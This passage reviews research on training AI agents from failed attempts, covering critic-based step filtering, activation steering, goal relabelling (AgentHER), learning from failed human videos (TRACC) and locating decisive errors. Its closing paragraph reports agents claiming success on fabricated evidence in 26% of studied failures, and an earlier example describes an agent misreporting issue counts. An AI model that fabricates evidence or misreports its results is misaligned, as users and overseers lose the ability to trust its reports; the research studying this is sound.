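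They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts from a public collection in which 61% of attempts had failed. Labelling the failures cost $660. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, that each trained model solved.

| Training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failures, all steps | 28.5% |
| Failures without harmful steps | 29.7% |
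| Successes | 30.9% |
| Successes and failures, all steps | 28.5% |
| Successes, plus failures without harmful steps | 32.2% |
| Successes and failures, both without harmful steps | 29.4% |

Training on failures alone gave the model most of its improvement, much as in the ten-decision example. Adding unfiltered failures to the successes made it worse, while adding filtered ones produced a small gain of 1.3 points. Slinko and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points for that gain, but they also found that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. They didn't test whether another 5,000 successes would have helped more.

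The gain may be small because the critic was inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it identified only 28% of the harmful ones, so the model probably kept copying most of the mistakes. People judged that about 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. These false alarms could explain why filtering the successes as well lowered the score. The critic was instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path it could generate, so a detour that taught the agent something useful can look harmful.

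### Comparing good and bad steps in one attempt

Simple rules can find some bad steps without a critic. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, call a step degenerate if it repeats the previous command exactly or triggers an error message, and call the other steps in the failed attempt effective. They average the model's internal activations over each group of steps and find the main direction in which the two groups differ across similar past tasks. During a new task, they add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations, which steers the model towards the effective steps without training.

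Across four simulated environments, the method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 30.6 to 36.3. Giving the model written workflows instead raised it to 37.9, and using both raised it to 41.9. These averages don't isolate the effect of comparing parts of a single attempt, because on some tasks the method compared whole successes with whole failures. The rules also miss any mistake that produces no error message, such as a wrong turn off the motorway.

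### Giving the attempt a new goal

If a driver ends up at a stadium by mistake, the drive is still a correct example of how to reach the stadium. Hindsight experience replay (2017) used this idea to train robots by replacing the goal of a failed attempt with whatever the robot had achieved. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies it to language-model agents that browse websites and call online tools.

AgentHER first discards attempts with serious faults, such as invented observations, and lists what each remaining attempt achieved. GPT-4o-mini then writes a new request that the attempt would satisfy, and Qwen2.5-72B checks whether the attempt satisfies it. If either model's confidence in the request is too low, AgentHER tries again, for up to three tries in total. It found acceptable new requests for 71.5% of 3,000 failed attempts at tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, at a total cost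 of about $3.

Ding tested the trained models on 200 other WebArena tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random new goals | 20.4% |
| ETO, which contrasts successes and failures on the same task | 21.0% |
| Successes, plus workflows extracted from them | 22.4% |
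| AgentHER | 26.5% |

AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 points across four models and two benchmarks. Accurate relabelling seems to explain only part of this, because in the table even relabelling with random goals beat training on successes alone. Some of the benefit came from a DPO stage, in which the same attempt is the preferred answer to the new request and the rejected answer to the old one. This stage penalises every step under the original goal, including the sound ones, but removing it lowered the score to 24.0%.

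A new goal can be too easy to teach much. Almost any drive would satisfy "drive somewhere". In one of Ding's examples, the original request was for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open after 9 pm on Sundays. The new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu. Ding's instructions call for a request as complex as the original, but this one drops the conditions the agent had failed to meet. If many examples were like this, the training data would contain few attempts that meet a difficult condition.

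The new label can also be wrong. People judged 97% of a sample of the accepted WebArena goals to be valid, but one of the paper's examples looks mistaken. The agent had to list which of a user's open issues on a software project had not been updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, eight of which had been updated recently, but reported eight open issues and no old ones. Ding describes this as a search with no matching results, although the counts suggest three matches. The new request was to list all the open issues, and both models accepted the attempt as a success even though its final summary leaves out three of the 11.

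### Inferring what the person meant to do

Relabelling the drive means no longer trying to reach the airport. *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) instead keeps the original goal and the usable start of the attempt, and lets the learner find its own way to finish. The method, TRACC, teaches a simulated humanoid robot from a single video of a person failing at a task, such as jumping onto a box.

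Software first reconstructs the person's movements and adapts them to the robot's body. GPT-5 looks at frames from the video, infers what the person was trying to do, writes three possible reward functions and estimates when the movement stops being useful. The robot learns to copy the movement, then trains on the reward

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\, r_{\text{track}},$$

where $r_{\text{track}}$ rewards copying the video. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero just before the estimated cut-off. After that, the robot can no longer see the person's movement and has to finish the task using the task reward.

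| Task | Success with TRACC | Success with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kick a football into a goal | 100% | 0% |
| Walk along a log | 100% | 0% |
| Kick a target | 99% | 0% |
| Jump onto a box | 76% | 0% |
| Handstand | 56% | 0% |
| Backflip | 42% | 0% |

Robots trained on the task reward alone rarely fell over but never completed a task, so the failed human attempts supplied something useful. Idrees and Choi found no earlier method that learns from the same kind of data, so they compared TRACC only with reduced versions of itself. They also chose videos that had a useful beginning and a goal the simulator could represent.

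GPT-5's estimates were sometimes far off. In the handstand video, it estimated that the useful movement ended at about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, when the failure first became visible. The robot did best when it followed the person until about 6.7 seconds, because by then the movement had brought it upside down onto its hands. For the backflip, the reward gave so little weight to turning over that a robot that stopped following the person early just jumped backwards and landed on its feet.

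A model can also infer the wrong goal. Someone who saw only the end of the airport drive might conclude that the driver was going to a match. Catching such a mistake requires a person who knows the goal. Idrees and Choi wrote the tests of success by hand and kept whichever of the three rewards led to the most successes, so they would probably have discarded a reward for the wrong goal.

### Finding the decisive error

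Researchers who study agents' failures usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models could locate fewer than 15% of these steps in attempts by teams of agents.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) tests whether a model can find the step where a coding attempt went wrong, using 102 failed attempts that average 52 steps. Given a whole attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the exact step 24.5% of the time. The paper's own method hides irrelevant output, uses the failed software test as a clue and lets the model look up hidden details. This raised the figure to 52.0%, or 65.7% if an answer within three steps counts as correct. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark is also easier than real use. Wang and colleagues started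 with 500 attempts and kept only those with a clear task and exactly one failing test, because several failing tests could point to different errors.

Taken literally, the definition could also count a good step as the mistake, since a better first step might have led to success too. Wang and colleagues therefore told their annotators to mark a step only if the agent had settled on a wrong direction. Two annotators working separately agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 30 of the attempts, the annotators corrected the marked step and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, although correcting a different step might have worked as well.

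The decisive error is hard to find partly because its effects appear late. In the 1,184 failed attempts that Zhao and colleagues annotated for *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one case, an agent's command to enter a folder failed without a message at step 2, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and no error appeared until step 23. A designer who kept everything before the first error message would keep the mistake and 20 steps that depended on it. In the handstand video, the same rule would have discarded several seconds of useful movement.

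Finding the decisive error wouldn't be enough for step filtering, because an attempt may contain other poor steps, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model to pick the first mistake over later steps that repeat or amplify it. This is sensible for diagnosis, but a filter that removed only the first mistake would leave those later steps in the training data. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) has annotators mark every step that contributed to a failure, which suits filtering better but takes more work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to avoid that work by learning from failed attempts without step labels.

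The later steps can be the worst ones to copy. In 26% of the failed attempts that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, usually after it could no longer recover. If a designer removed only the decisive error, a model trained on the remaining steps would learn to fabricate evidence and claim success too.
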